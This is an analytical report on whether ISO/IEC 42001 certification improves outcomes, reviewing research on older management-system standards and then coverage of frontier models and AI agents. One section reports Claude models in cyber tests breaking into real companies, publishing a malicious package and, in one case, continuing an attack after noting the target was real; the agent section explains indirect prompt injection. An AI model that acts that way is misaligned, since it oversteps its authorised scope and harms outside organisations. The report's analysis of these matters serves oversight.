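The closest evidence on outcomes is second-hand. *CORTEX* cites Mazzinghy and colleagues (2025) on logistics and Ranjbar and colleagues (2024) on clinical settings, and says both report gains in resilience, reputation and customer trust after organisations implemented ISO/IEC 42001. None of these is a count of errors, complaints or people harmed. A better reputation could even do harm if it leads customers to put more trust in a system that has not improved. The standard was also so new that a study published in 2024 could draw on at most a year of experience.

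Accounts by individual companies don't show whether certified companies have fewer failures. *TVS Sidekick* describes regular feedback interviews with staff, but doesn't compare the firm with a similar one that lacks a management system. *CEDAR-42001* applies its assessment method in hindsight to an incident involving a Cruise robotaxi, which can show how the method works but covers only one known failure.

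Evidence about the older standards is a reasonable substitute for evidence about ISO/IEC 42001 because the standards work in much the same way. The older ones have been around long enough for researchers to compare thousands of workplaces over many years, using injury and emissions records that governments collect for other reasons.

### Were certified firms better to begin with?

*Enhancing OSH Performance* uses data on 100 organisations to study ISO 45001, the current international standard for health and safety at work. Certified organisations had lower injury rates and fewer deaths than uncertified ones. Certification may have prevented accidents, or safe organisations may have been more likely to become certified (a selection effect). Separating these explanations is the main difficulty in this field.

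One remedy is to match each certified firm with an uncertified firm in the same industry that has a similar size and record. Few firms match on everything, so researchers often combine the known characteristics into a propensity score, the estimated probability that a firm with those characteristics would certify. They then compare firms with similar scores.

Another remedy is to compare changes instead of levels, in what economists call a difference-in-differences design:

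effect = (certified after − certified before) − (uncertified after − uncertified before)

Suppose injuries at certified factories fall from 40 per 1,000 workers to 30, while those at uncertified factories fall from 60 to 55. The final figures alone suggest that certification prevents 25 injuries per 1,000 workers. But the certified factories were already 20 ahead, and the formula gives

(30 − 40) − (55 − 60) = −5

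so certification accounts for 5 of the 25 at most.

Even together, the two methods can't rule out every other explanation for a firm's improvement. A new director who cares about safety might seek a certificate and replace the oldest machines in the same year, and the estimated effect of the certificate would then include the effect of the new machines. A firm might also seek certification after an unusually bad year and then improve by chance.

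### Quality: ISO 9001

*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) examines what happened to employers and their staff after firms in California adopted ISO 9001, using a matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies. Finding good matches takes a large pool of firms because adoption is rare. In the data used for the propensity scores, it occurs in only about 0.6% of cases in a given year.

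Firms that adopted ISO 9001 were far less likely than the matched firms to go out of business. *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) reports that the adopters' injury rates also fell slightly, which is interesting because ISO 9001 isn't about injuries. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues explain that managers who write down how people do a job can spot the dangerous steps and add precautions.

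The survival result is harder to apply to safety, because a certificate can keep a firm in business by winning contracts even if its products don't change. For a company that sells applicant-screening software, the result is a decent commercial argument for certification, but it provides little evidence that certification protects applicants.

### Pollution: ISO 14001

ISO 14001 shares a weakness with ISO/IEC 42001. It requires firms to manage a problem but does not say how far they must reduce it. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with weak swords*, call it a programme with a "weak sword" because its monitoring and sanctions are weak. They expected that firms might shirk, but among the more than 3,000 US facilities they analysed, certified ones cut their pollution more than uncertified ones did.

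In the *American Journal of Political Science*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) examined nearly 3,700 facilities regulated under the US Clean Air Act. They found that, as a group, facilities certified to ISO 14001 complied with the law better than they would have without certification. They accounted for each facility's earlier compliance record and tried to correct for the possibility that good compliance leads to certification rather than the reverse.

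Studies elsewhere are less encouraging. *The impact of ISO 14001 on corporate environmental performance* compared 66 Swedish manufacturers that had an environmental management system with 50 that did not, over 12 years. After accounting for improvements that firms had made before adopting the system, it found no statistically significant difference in the rate of improvement in any of six environmental areas. With only 116 firms, the study could easily have missed a modest effect, and it suggests a possible benefit for energy use.

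Mexican data on more than 80,000 facilities suggest selection in the opposite direction. Plants that environmental regulators had recently fined were more likely to certify, and a manager who has to explain a fine has an obvious reason to want a certificate. Regulators later fined certified plants just as often as similar uncertified ones.

When Sartor, Orzes and colleagues reviewed the literature in *ISO 14001 standard* (2019), after about twenty years of research, the results still conflicted. Part of the disagreement may come from the comparison group. *Which types of environmental management systems are related to greater environmental improvements* (2020) reports that the vast majority of facilities with an environmental management system, or parts of one, never have it certified. An uncertified plant may therefore follow much the same procedures as a certified one. Comparing the two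 would then measure what the certificate adds rather than the benefit of the system itself.

### Injuries: OHSAS 18001

The most convincing evidence in favour of management-system standards concerns OHSAS 18001, the predecessor of ISO 45001. In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with official injury data for individual American workplaces. They found that workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. They used matching and difference-in-differences to separate this selection effect from the effect of certification itself. They estimated that certification reduced injury and illness cases by 20%, and cases serious enough to involve a job transfer or restricted work by 24%.

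A workplace that would otherwise have had ten injury cases a year would have about eight. That is a large effect for a standard that sets no maximum injury rate. The certification records came from some of the world's largest certification bodies, which have an interest in the result, but the injury figures came from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Employers supply those figures, so a change in how carefully a firm records injuries could bias the result in either direction.

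Viswanathan and colleagues call their results "promising evidence" that ISO 45001 will also prove effective. Bureau Veritas, which sells certification, goes further in *Harvard study shows health safety management systems make safer workplace*, declaring the results applicable to such systems "across the board".

In a Spanish study, Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues interviewed managers at 5,147 firms, 1,898 of them certified to OHSAS 18001, to compare accidents over the previous two years.

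| Accidents per 1,000 employees | Certified | Uncertified |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 54.3 | 62.4 |
| Serious | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Fatal | 0.59 | 0.05 |

Only the difference in fatal accidents is statistically significant, and certified firms have the higher average. This does not establish that the standard causes deaths. If the average counts every firm equally, as the description suggests, one death at a certified firm with ten employees adds about 0.05 to the certified figure, as much as the whole average for uncertified firms. The gap also comes mainly from one group, extraction and manufacturing.

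The results for minor accidents make more sense sector by sector, because firms in dangerous industries are more likely to be certified. Building firms had 150 minor accidents per 1,000 employees, and 45% of the firms were certified. In public administration and education, the figures were 18 accidents and 29%. Within the building sector, however, certified firms had 105 minor accidents per 1,000 employees, compared with 186 at uncertified firms. Certified firms can therefore be among the safer firms in their industry even if the industry itself is more dangerous. This fits the American result, because Viswanathan and colleagues compared similar workplaces.

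The Spanish study can't show that certification caused the difference among building firms. The certified firms were larger, and larger firms tend to have fewer minor accidents per employee. The data also come from a single survey, with no figures from before certification. The 37% certification rate seems very high for a sample with over 1,400 firms of fewer than ten people. Some managers may have confused an ordinary safety system with a certified one, although the researchers checked some answers against outside data.

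Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, studied 211 certified manufacturers listed on American stock markets. They compared each firm's results after certification with those expected without it. Safety, sales growth, productivity and profit all improved. The gains were larger at firms with more complex operations and tighter coupling, where a fault in one part quickly affects the next.

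### Security: ISO/IEC 27001

ISO/IEC 27001 would be the most useful comparison, because it also deals with software and because firms such as TVS SCS UK build their AI management systems on it. But nobody appears to have published a study of security breaches as careful as the American study of injuries.

The effect of certification on breaches would be hard to study, since a firm can have a breach without knowing. Suppose a certified firm has 10 breaches and detects 8, while an uncertified firm has 15 and detects 5. The certified firm is safer, but its records show more breaches. A researcher who relied on reported breaches would conclude that the standard had failed, even though improving detection is one of its purposes.

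Profit and sales are easier to measure than the outcomes a standard is meant to improve, but they are a poor substitute. A supplier that wins a bank's business with its ISO/IEC 27001 certificate will have higher sales whether or not it has kept out any intruders.

### Certificates without the practice

Averages across certified firms hide large differences in what those firms do. A firm is decoupled when it holds a certificate but its daily practice departs from the certified procedures. The screening company would be decoupled if its engineers released new versions whenever they liked and filled in the test records shortly before the auditors arrived.

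Aravind and Christmann (2011), cited by Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues, measured how well individual facilities certified to ISO 14001 had put the standard's requirements into practice, and compared their environmental performance with that of uncertified facilities. As a group, the certified facilities performed no differently from the uncertified ones. Only those that had implemented the standard well did better.

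This could explain why so many studies find small or inconsistent effects. If half the certified firms in a sample cut their pollution by 20% and the other half change nothing, the average cut is only 10%, and a study with a hundred firms may miss it. A buyer who knows only that a firm is certified also can't tell whether that firm has cut its pollution.

Selection is a problem for this comparison too. A facility that follows its procedures carefully probably has good managers, who might have cut pollution without ISO 14001. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that good implementation and good performance go together than that one causes the other.

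Customers seem to influence which firms take a standard seriously. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, found that ISO-certified firms in China chose how far to comply based on what customers wanted, whether customers monitored them, what sanctions they expected and what they were capable of. So an employer who asks the screening company for last month's test results may do more for applicants than one who only asks to see the certificate.

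### What carries over to AI

The benefits are best established for workplace injuries, which suit a management system unusually well. People notice injuries, employers have to record them, and the causes are mostly familiar. If three workers cut their hands on the same machine, the firm knows the machine needs a guard, and it can count the cuts afterwards to see whether the guard worked. ISO/IEC 42001 uses the same cycle of monitoring and correction, which depends on the firm finding out when something has gone wrong.

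Some AI errors are as easy to count as injuries. A bank can check how often its fraud detector freezes an honest customer's card, because customers call to complain. The screening company can run the same applications through each new version and see whose scores change. Software also has an advantage over a factory, since engineers can repeat a test thousands of times without hurting anyone. For errors like these, the injury evidence is a fair reason to expect that certification could help.

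Other harms give firms much less evidence to learn from. When a hiring tool wrongly rejects a qualified applicant, neither the applicant nor the employer knows it made a mistake. A harm may also be so new that nobody has thought to look for it, or so rare that a firm sees no cases before a disaster. If a chatbot gives no dangerous answers in 1,000 test conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. At 100,000 conversations a month, that would mean about 300 dangerous answers a month.

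Public records of AI failures are at an early stage. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) cites the AI Incident Database, which catalogues failures so that others can avoid repeating them, and a 2025 proposal for a common reporting framework with 29 criteria. A catalogue of failures isn't enough to calculate an accident rate, because nobody knows how many failures went unreported or how often the systems ran without failing.

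Rarity would also make it hard to evaluate ISO/IEC 42001 itself. Suppose certification really does cut serious AI incidents by 20%, as OHSAS 18001 apparently did for injuries. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, a simple comparison of two groups of equal size needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 + 0.8) ÷ (1 − 0.8)² ≈ 353

incidents in the uncertified group, and about 282 in the certified one. If an uncertified firm has a serious incident once every ten years, each group has to contribute about 3,530 firm-years. With the estimated 350 or so certified organisations, that would take ten years, and only if every firm reported every incident. By then the firms would have replaced their models many times over.

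Management-system standards also seem to work better against harms to a firm's own workers than against harms to outsiders. The evidence for OHSAS 18001, which covers workplace safety, is stronger than the evidence for ISO 14001, which covers environmental management, and Responsible Care did better on accidents than on emissions. The 20% reduction in injuries is therefore probably too optimistic a guide to harms to outsiders, such as rejected applicants.

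Researchers could test the effect of certification without waiting for better incident records. They could send pairs of invented job applications, identical except for, say, a career gap, to screening tools from vendors that are about to certify and from similar vendors that aren't, then send the same applications again a year or two later. This would give a before-and-after comparison of the products themselves, with the larger samples that studies of rare incidents lack, but only for harms that researchers have thought to test.

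### The case for basic discipline

A defender of ISO/IEC 42001 could argue that the immaturity of AI risk management is a reason to adopt the standard, because young fields have the most to gain from a management system. Factories in rich countries had safety officers, insurers and inspectors long before OHSAS 18001, and certification still seems to have reduced injuries there. Many companies that use AI have no list of their systems and nobody in charge of complaints, so simple measures should achieve more.

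Lo and colleagues offer some support, since the firms with the most complex and tightly coupled operations gained most. AI systems are also complex, and a fault in a model can reach every customer at once. But the firms in the study were manufacturers, whose hazards are long known. The finding suggests that procedures help when many known things can go wrong together, but it doesn't show that they help with hazards nobody has identified yet.

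The argument is persuasive for ordinary carelessness. If the screening company has been releasing versions without testing them, or ignoring an engineer who keeps pointing out the problem with career gaps, a named owner and a compulsory test will probably prevent some bad rejections, and neither requires new science. For harms the company doesn't know how to test for, the same discipline will mainly produce a better record of what it tried. That record could help other developers learn faster, if the company lets them see it.

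## How far the standard covers frontier models

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. ISO/IEC 42001 has no clause specifically on frontier models, but parts of it apply to them. The company with the applicant-screening tool can list most of the ways its product might go wrong, because the product does one job. This is much harder for the developer of a frontier model, which may write software, answer medical questions and help someone plan an attack. Several developers have published their own policies for the most serious of these risks, and the EU has a code of practice for them.

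### What frontier frameworks ask for

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which a developer commits to extra tests and safeguards as its models become more dangerous. Anthropic first published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to Anthropic's transparency page, updated in July 2026, the policy sets thresholds at which the company adds safeguards. The thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems (ones with aims their developer did not intend) in high-stakes settings, and automated research in fields such as AI itself. A second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, also covers cyberattacks, sabotage, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

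The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out similar commitments. Developers choose whether to sign the Code, but the duties behind it come from the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the chapter goes far beyond current industry practice.

The table pairs the main demands of these documents with the closest parts of ISO/IEC 42001.

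| Frontier frameworks ask for | Closest part of ISO/IEC 42001 | What that part requires |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and tests for them | 6.1.1 (risk criteria), A.6.2.4 (verification and validation) | Set criteria for acceptable risk and define how to test; neither names a capability |
| Safeguards tied to each threshold | 6.1.3 (risk treatment), A.6.2.5 (deployment) | Choose controls for risks that need treatment, and meet appropriate requirements before deployment |
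| Protection of model weights | A.4.5 (computing resources), A.6.2.6 (operation and monitoring) | Document computing resources, and define what running and monitoring the system involves |
| Controls on the developer's own use of a model | A.9.2 to A.9.4 (use of AI systems) | Define processes and objectives for responsible use, and keep to the intended uses |
| Conditions for stopping development or release | 6.1.3 (risk treatment) | Designated managers approve the treatment plan and accept the remaining risk; no result forces them to stop |
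| Serious-incident reports to a regulator | A.8.4 and A.8.5 (information for others), 10.2 (corrective action) | Plan how to tell users about incidents, determine reporting obligations, and correct nonconformities; no fixed deadline |

Of these, only clauses 6.1.1, 6.1.3 and 10.2 are compulsory.

Under ISO/IEC 42001, a developer's impact assessment has to consider foreseeable misuse, and its risk assessment has to consider consequences for society. An auditor therefore has grounds to ask how the developer assessed the chance that its model would help someone make a biological weapon. But suppose the developer used a weak test, such as asking the model ten textbook questions, and rated the risk as low. The auditor would have to argue that the method was invalid, without a clause that describes a valid one.

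The gap is widest for model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that the Code bases a developer's security measures on a stated "Security Goal", and that these measures include protecting unreleased model parameters and guarding against insiders. No control in ISO/IEC 42001 requires a developer to protect the weights, although the guidance in Annex B mentions model theft as a threat. Such protection arguably belongs under ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, which many AI companies are already certified to. But that standard also leaves the choice of safeguards to the organisation, so holding both certificates doesn't show that the weights are safe from a well-funded spy.

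The controls on use could cover a developer's own engineers when they work with an unreleased model. These controls require the developer to keep to the model's intended uses, but the developer defines those uses itself. A stated use of "AI research" would permit almost anything an engineer does with the model.

The Code also lets developers define their own levels of risk and decide which ones are acceptable, much as clause 6.1.1 of ISO/IEC 42001 does. But it names risks they have to assess, and it bars them from proceeding with a model whose risks they have judged unacceptable. Before placing a model on the market, they must also send a report on its risks and safeguards to the EU's AI Office, which supervises these models. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor, by contrast, may not see a model's risk assessment until months after its release.

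The Code and ISO/IEC 42001 differ similarly on incident reporting. According to the law firm BCLP, the Code sets deadlines of two days for reporting a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a developer to work out its reporting obligations and have a plan for informing users, but the developer chooses the deadline if no law or contract sets one.

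### Auditing a developer against its own framework

A defender of the standard could argue that these gaps matter little because a developer can fill them by adopting its own frontier framework as its risk criteria. Auditors would then check whether the developer follows it. The standard's introduction, in the text at iTeh, supports this by allowing an organisation to combine "generally accepted frameworks", other standards and its own experience to manage risk.

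Suppose a developer's framework forbids releasing a model that crosses the biological weapons threshold until its safeguards have passed a test by outside experts. An auditor picks one release and asks for the records. The model crossed the threshold on 3 March and the developer released it on 20 March, but the experts' report is dated 2 April. This is a nonconformity, and probably a major one. Without the audit, the public might never have learned that the developer broke its promise.

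So the argument works for skipped steps and late tests if the developer makes the framework part of its AI management system, which it has no duty to do. It could write separate, milder criteria for the certificate and treat the frontier framework as a public policy outside the audit. It could also limit the scope to its business products and leave out the research group that trains the models.

Much of a frontier framework also depends on expert judgement. An auditor can easily check whether a test took place before a release, but would find it much harder to check whether a model would give "significant" help to someone with little training in biology. An auditor with the required year of AI-related work may know nothing about pathogens. The certification body could bring in a biologist, but the developer may consider the test questions too dangerous to share.

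Anthropic describes its certificate as part of an effort to obtain "independent validation of our risk frameworks". Readers could take this to mean that auditors checked its Responsible Scaling Policy. The auditors may have done so, but Anthropic does not say so on its transparency page or in its announcement of the certificate.

### When the developer rewrites its framework

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. In the earlier policy, Anthropic pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new one, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

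Suppose Anthropic's AI management system uses the policy as its risk criteria. In January 2026, the company finds that a model in development needs safeguards that aren't ready, but with a competitor close behind, it continues development. This breaks its own rule, and an auditor who finds the records can report a nonconformity even if the rule has since changed. If the same thing happens in March, under the changed rule, continuing may conform, although the model is just as dangerous.

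Several requirements affect how a company makes such a change, but none prevents it from accepting more risk than before. Clause 6.3 requires the company to plan changes to the management system, and under ISO/IEC 17021-1 it must tell its certification body about major ones. If the AI policy contains the old promise, the company has to amend that too, or its documents will contradict each other. An auditor could object if nobody approved the rewrite or if staff hadn't heard about it.

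The best textual argument against weakening a safeguard is the standard's requirement for continual improvement. iTeh's text defines this as "recurring activity to enhance performance", with a note that performance includes the results of using AI systems as well as those of the management system. An auditor could argue that a company that drops a safeguard isn't enhancing performance. However, under clause 5.2, the company must commit to improving the management system, not to making each model safer. Anthropic could point to its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months and has outside reviewers examine, as an improvement, and an auditor has no scale for weighing them against a dropped pledge.

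A developer that rewrote its criteria would therefore probably still conform to the standard. This flexibility has some value, because a developer may learn that it set a threshold in the wrong place, and developers would be less willing to write strict criteria if they couldn't change them later. But it limits the assurance an audit against self-chosen criteria can give, since the audit can stop a developer from quietly ignoring its rules but not from openly changing them.

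Outsiders know about the February change because Anthropic publishes the policy. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't require publication. The Code is stricter and calls for signatories to record how and why they changed their framework and to give the AI Office the new version.

### Anthropic's certificate

Anthropic (2025) announced on 13 January 2025 that it was one of the first frontier developers to gain accredited certification to ISO/IEC 42001. Schellman, a certification body accredited by ANAB, issued the certificate. The announcement says the certificate shows that the company has a "comprehensive framework" for managing the risks of its AI systems. It doesn't state the certificate's scope, and directs readers to the company's Trust Center for the certificate itself.

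Other public pages don't make the scope clear either. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) has an entry for the certification, dated 21 October 2025, but the entry gives no scope. An Anthropic help page lists ISO/IEC 42001 among the certifications for its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the programming interface that businesses build on, and refers users of the consumer versions to a separate page. This suggests that the certificate centres on business products, but it doesn't show whether the scope includes training new models or testing them before release.

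The scope should be clear from a sentence or two on the certificate. A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025) for Automation Anywhere, a software company, ties the certification to a defined scope. A buyer can ask Anthropic or Schellman for the scope of Anthropic's certification.

### The July 2026 disclosure

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three outside organisations during tests. Anthropic began checking its records a week earlier, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

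The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into another machine on a network and find a hidden piece of information. According to its instructions, the model was in a simulation with no internet access, but it could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment.

In the first incident, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, taking login credentials and gaining access to several hundred rows of customer or business data in a live database. In all four runs, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it continued the attack.

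Claude Mythos 5 caused the second incident by publishing a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of Python code. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. In the third incident, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded in its reasoning that the target was real.

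None of this proves that Anthropic failed to conform to ISO/IEC 42001, because no requirement says that a model must never attack an outside system. These documents would help to settle the question:

- The scope statement would show whether tests of unreleased models belong to the certified management system at all.
- The Statement of Applicability would show whether Anthropic had adopted the controls on suppliers, monitoring and event logs.
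- The written procedure for cyber tests might require someone to confirm that the environment was offline. If nobody did, that is a nonconformity. If the procedure had no such step, an auditor could ask whether the risk assessment had considered that a model might reach real systems.
- The agreement with Irregular would show who was responsible for blocking internet access. Control A.10.2 requires an organisation to allocate such responsibilities among itself and its partners. A misunderstanding suggests that they hadn't done so clearly, but it is also possible that the agreement was clear and somebody misread it.
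- The corrective action records would show whether the company found the causes and checked that its fixes worked.

Companies usually keep most of these documents confidential. Anthropic was in talks with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, about a review with access to all the transcripts. The review could explain a great deal about the models' behaviour, but METR isn't Anthropic's certification body and wouldn't rule on whether the company conforms to the standard.

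Anthropic's response resembles what clause 10.2 requires. The company stopped all cyber tests on the day it found suspicious transcripts, looked for similar cases in 141,006 test runs, and contacted the affected organisations within four days of identifying the incidents. But a rival's disclosure, rather than an audit or routine monitoring, prompted the search, and the earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic acknowledges that real-time monitoring could have revealed the problem sooner.

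The incidents also expose a gap in A.8.4, the control on incident communication, which requires a plan for telling an AI system's users about incidents. The three organisations weren't using Claude in these tests. They were more like the rejected applicants, who were harmed by the system but were outside the contract. A developer could include such organisations in its plan as interested parties, and Anthropic did contact these three or try to, but A.8.4 doesn't require developers to do either.

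Could a better audit have caught the problem? Only six of the 141,006 runs led to a break-in. An auditor who read 1,000 of them, chosen at random, would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one:

1 − (1 − 1,000 ÷ 141,006)⁶ ≈ 0.04

The auditor would need to read about 55,000 to reach a 95% chance. Asking for proof that one of Irregular's test environments had no route to the internet would have been far quicker, but an auditor would have to know that such tests take place, consider them in scope and think to ask.

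### Other developers' certificates

CEPA, a think tank in Washington, names AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM as holders of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, but says AWS, Google and Microsoft are certified only for parts of their AI operations. AWS tells customers that only the products and services listed on its certificate are in scope. The scope matters because a cloud company can sell access to a frontier model that another company trained. A certificate for the cloud service covers how the seller manages that service, and may provide no information about how the developer tested the model. The same gap can exist within one company if a cloud division holds the certificate and a separate laboratory trains the model.

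| Developer | Public evidence of certification | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Company announcement naming the certification body | Help page lists it for commercial products |
| AWS | Company announcement and FAQ | Services listed on the certificate |
| Google | Named by CEPA | Parts of its AI operations |
| Microsoft | Named by CEPA | Parts of its AI operations |
| OpenAI | Sources conflict | Unconfirmed |

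Sources conflict on whether OpenAI is certified. StackPosture, a website that tracks software vendors' certificates, says it confirmed an ISO/IEC 42001 certification on OpenAI's trust portal on 10 June 2026. CEPA also counts the company as certified. But OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), dated 28 July, has no column for the standard. It lists ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 27701 (privacy) and SOC 2 for business products, along with two American government schemes. The introduction to OpenAI's *Trust Portal* names four ISO certifications, none of which is ISO/IEC 42001.

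The July page is weaker evidence against certification than it looks, because it also leaves out ISO 27017 and ISO 27018, two cloud standards that the portal's introduction says OpenAI holds. StackPosture can also be wrong, since its change history records that it once gave OpenAI a link belonging to another company. None of these pages names a certification body or a scope for an OpenAI certificate. OpenAI may well be certified, but a buyer who needs to rely on that should get the certificate or look for it in the accreditors' database.

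CEPA's list doesn't include Meta or xAI. That isn't proof that they lack certificates, because the list makes no claim to be complete.

### One audit a year, a new model every month

Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025, so on the usual timetable its first surveillance audit was due by about January 2026 and the next would follow around January 2027. Between those dates, the company had brought out at least ten models by the end of September 2026:

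- Claude Opus 4.6, in February
- Mythos Preview, which it offered only to selected organisations
- Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8
- Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share a system card from June
- Opus 5, in July
- Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, in September. Reuters reported the launch of Opus 5.5 on the 22nd, in *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (2026).

That is roughly one model a month, not counting research models that never go on sale, such as the one in the third incident.

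The number of releases alone isn't a serious problem for an auditor, who can look at all ten or a dozen, at least briefly. That would be impossible at a company with a thousand release records. If the developer uses the same procedure each time, the auditor can also learn a lot from two or three releases. A yearly audit of a stable process can therefore make sense even when the products change quickly.

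The delay between a model's release and the next audit is harder to defend. If releases are spread evenly over the year, the average wait is about six months. Opus 4.6 would wait about eleven months, during which at least nine newer models would have followed it. If the auditors found that the company had skipped one of its tests, the finding might improve the next release, but it would come too late for anyone the model had already harmed.

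The process may not be stable either. Within the same interval, Anthropic rewrote its main safety policy and discovered that some of its test environments were open to the internet. Schellman could visit at short notice to look into either event rather than wait until January. It could also agree with a developer to visit whenever a model crosses one of the developer's own danger thresholds, which would make more sense for a frontier developer than visiting on the certificate's anniversary.

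## How far the standard covers AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and acting on other systems. ISO/IEC 42001 has no clause specifically for agents, just as it has none for frontier models, but its general requirements apply to them. Suppose a company has a chatbot that suggests which cleaning supplies to buy, and an employee places the orders. The company then replaces the chatbot with an agent that can read the department's email, place orders itself and pass work, such as arranging a delivery, to the supplier's agent.

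### What changes when a system acts

If a chatbot suggests ordering 500 boxes of gloves instead of 50, the employee will probably notice, but an agent that makes the same mistake places the order without that check. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) names five features that set agents apart. Agents work through long sequences of steps, use tools to reach outside systems, run for longer between human checks, interact with other agents and meet situations their designers didn't foresee.

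Long sequences make small error rates matter. If the purchasing agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, its chance of finishing a 30-step purchase without a mistake is

0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74

An early mistake, such as misreading a quantity, can also carry through all the later steps.

Outsiders can influence the agent through its email. Language models don't reliably separate their owner's instructions from other text they read, so a fraudster could email the department "send all future payments to this account", and the agent might obey. This attack is called indirect prompt injection. Syed and colleagues cite a test of 30 agents on 1,054 cases, in which attacks on an agent built on GPT-4 succeeded about a quarter of the time. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so that rate is a poor guide to current models, but they still have the same underlying weakness.

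With the chatbot, the company mainly had to decide whether the suggestions were good enough. With the agent, it also needs to limit what the agent may do, decide when a person must approve an action, and have ways to stop the agent and to tell whose agent is at the other end of a conversation.

### Intended use and permissions

Three controls in Annex A require the company to define processes and objectives for responsible use of AI systems (A.9.2 and A.9.3) and to ensure that people use each system according to its intended uses and documentation (A.9.4). If the company documented an AI agent's intended use as "ordering routine supplies from approved suppliers", an auditor could object to staff having the agent lease cars.

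A.9.4's requirements are less clear when the agent itself does something the company wouldn't have approved. For example, it might buy a £3,000 carpet cleaner after calculating that the machine would save on supplies. No employee has misused the agent, so the company could argue that it has complied with the control. An auditor could reply that a system that makes such purchases is operating outside its intended use.

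On either reading, none of the three controls sets a permission limit. The company can write one into the agent's specification under A.6.2.2, which requires it to document requirements for new AI systems. The company decides whether the limit is £500 or £50,000, and whether to enforce it in the ordering software or only state it in the agent's instructions.

### Monitoring and stopping

Control A.6.2.6 requires the company to define and document what is needed for the agent's ongoing operation. In the Bureau of Indian Standards text, this "should" include at least monitoring, repairs, updates and support, but the list doesn't include a means of stopping the system.

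An agent can do a lot of damage before anyone looks at a report. If a fault makes the purchasing agent reorder the same gloves every minute from 6 pm to 8 am, it will place 840 orders overnight. A monthly spending review would count as monitoring, but it would find the problem weeks too late. The company needs an automatic cap on orders per hour, or an alert to somebody who can cut off the agent's access.

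Stopping an agent may not stop the work it has passed on. For example, a supplier's agent could already have booked lorries, so the shutdown procedure also has to cover open orders and tasks at other companies.

### Event logs

Under control A.6.2.8, the company decides at which stages to record event logs, but it should at least record them while the system is in use. The guidance on this control, as Aviso Consultancy reproduces it, includes tracing whether the system works as intended and recording the date and time of each use. Aviso words these as obligations, but Annex B only recommends them.

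The date and time of each use tell the company a fair amount about a chatbot that answers one question at a time. One use of the purchasing agent may involve dozens of emails and several orders. Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, propose a minimum record for any action that changes something outside the agent:

- whose authority the agent was using
- which rule applied, and whether it allowed or blocked the action
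- what the agent could see at the time, such as the remaining budget
- the exact action, including the recipient and the amount
- any human approval or exception
- a reference in the outside system, such as the purchase order number
- a link to the full sequence of steps.

The company could use this record to work out why it owns 500 boxes of gloves, but a log of times and dates, which could also satisfy A.6.2.8, might only show when it bought them.

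### Human oversight

No control in Annex A mentions human oversight. The guidance on roles in Annex B lists it among the areas that can require someone with defined responsibilities. A company could follow that guidance by appointing a head of agent oversight who reads a monthly summary and approves nothing in advance. Any firmer advice in Annex B would still be only guidance.

An approval point also needs a sensible threshold to work. Syed and colleagues list "approval fatigue" among the problems of systems that keep a person involved. If the agent places 400 orders a month and 20 of them exceed a £500 threshold, a manager can look at each one properly, but if the threshold is £20 and 380 orders exceed it, the manager will soon approve them without reading them. The standard leaves the company to find a sensible threshold, and the company can conform without one.

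### Third parties and the supplier's agent

The controls on third parties require the company to allocate responsibilities within the AI system's life cycle among its partners, suppliers and customers (A.10.2), and to have a process for checking that what suppliers provide fits its approach to responsible AI (A.10.3). These controls work well when applied to the software firm that built the purchasing agent, because the company can agree with that firm on who fixes faults and who responds to an attack.

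The glove supplier is a harder case because it sells the company gloves, not AI. The supplier's agent may still affect what the company's purchasing agent does, so a careful company would include the supplier's agent in its risk assessment. But no control in the standard requires either agent to identify itself, prove whom it represents or show that it has authority to make a deal.

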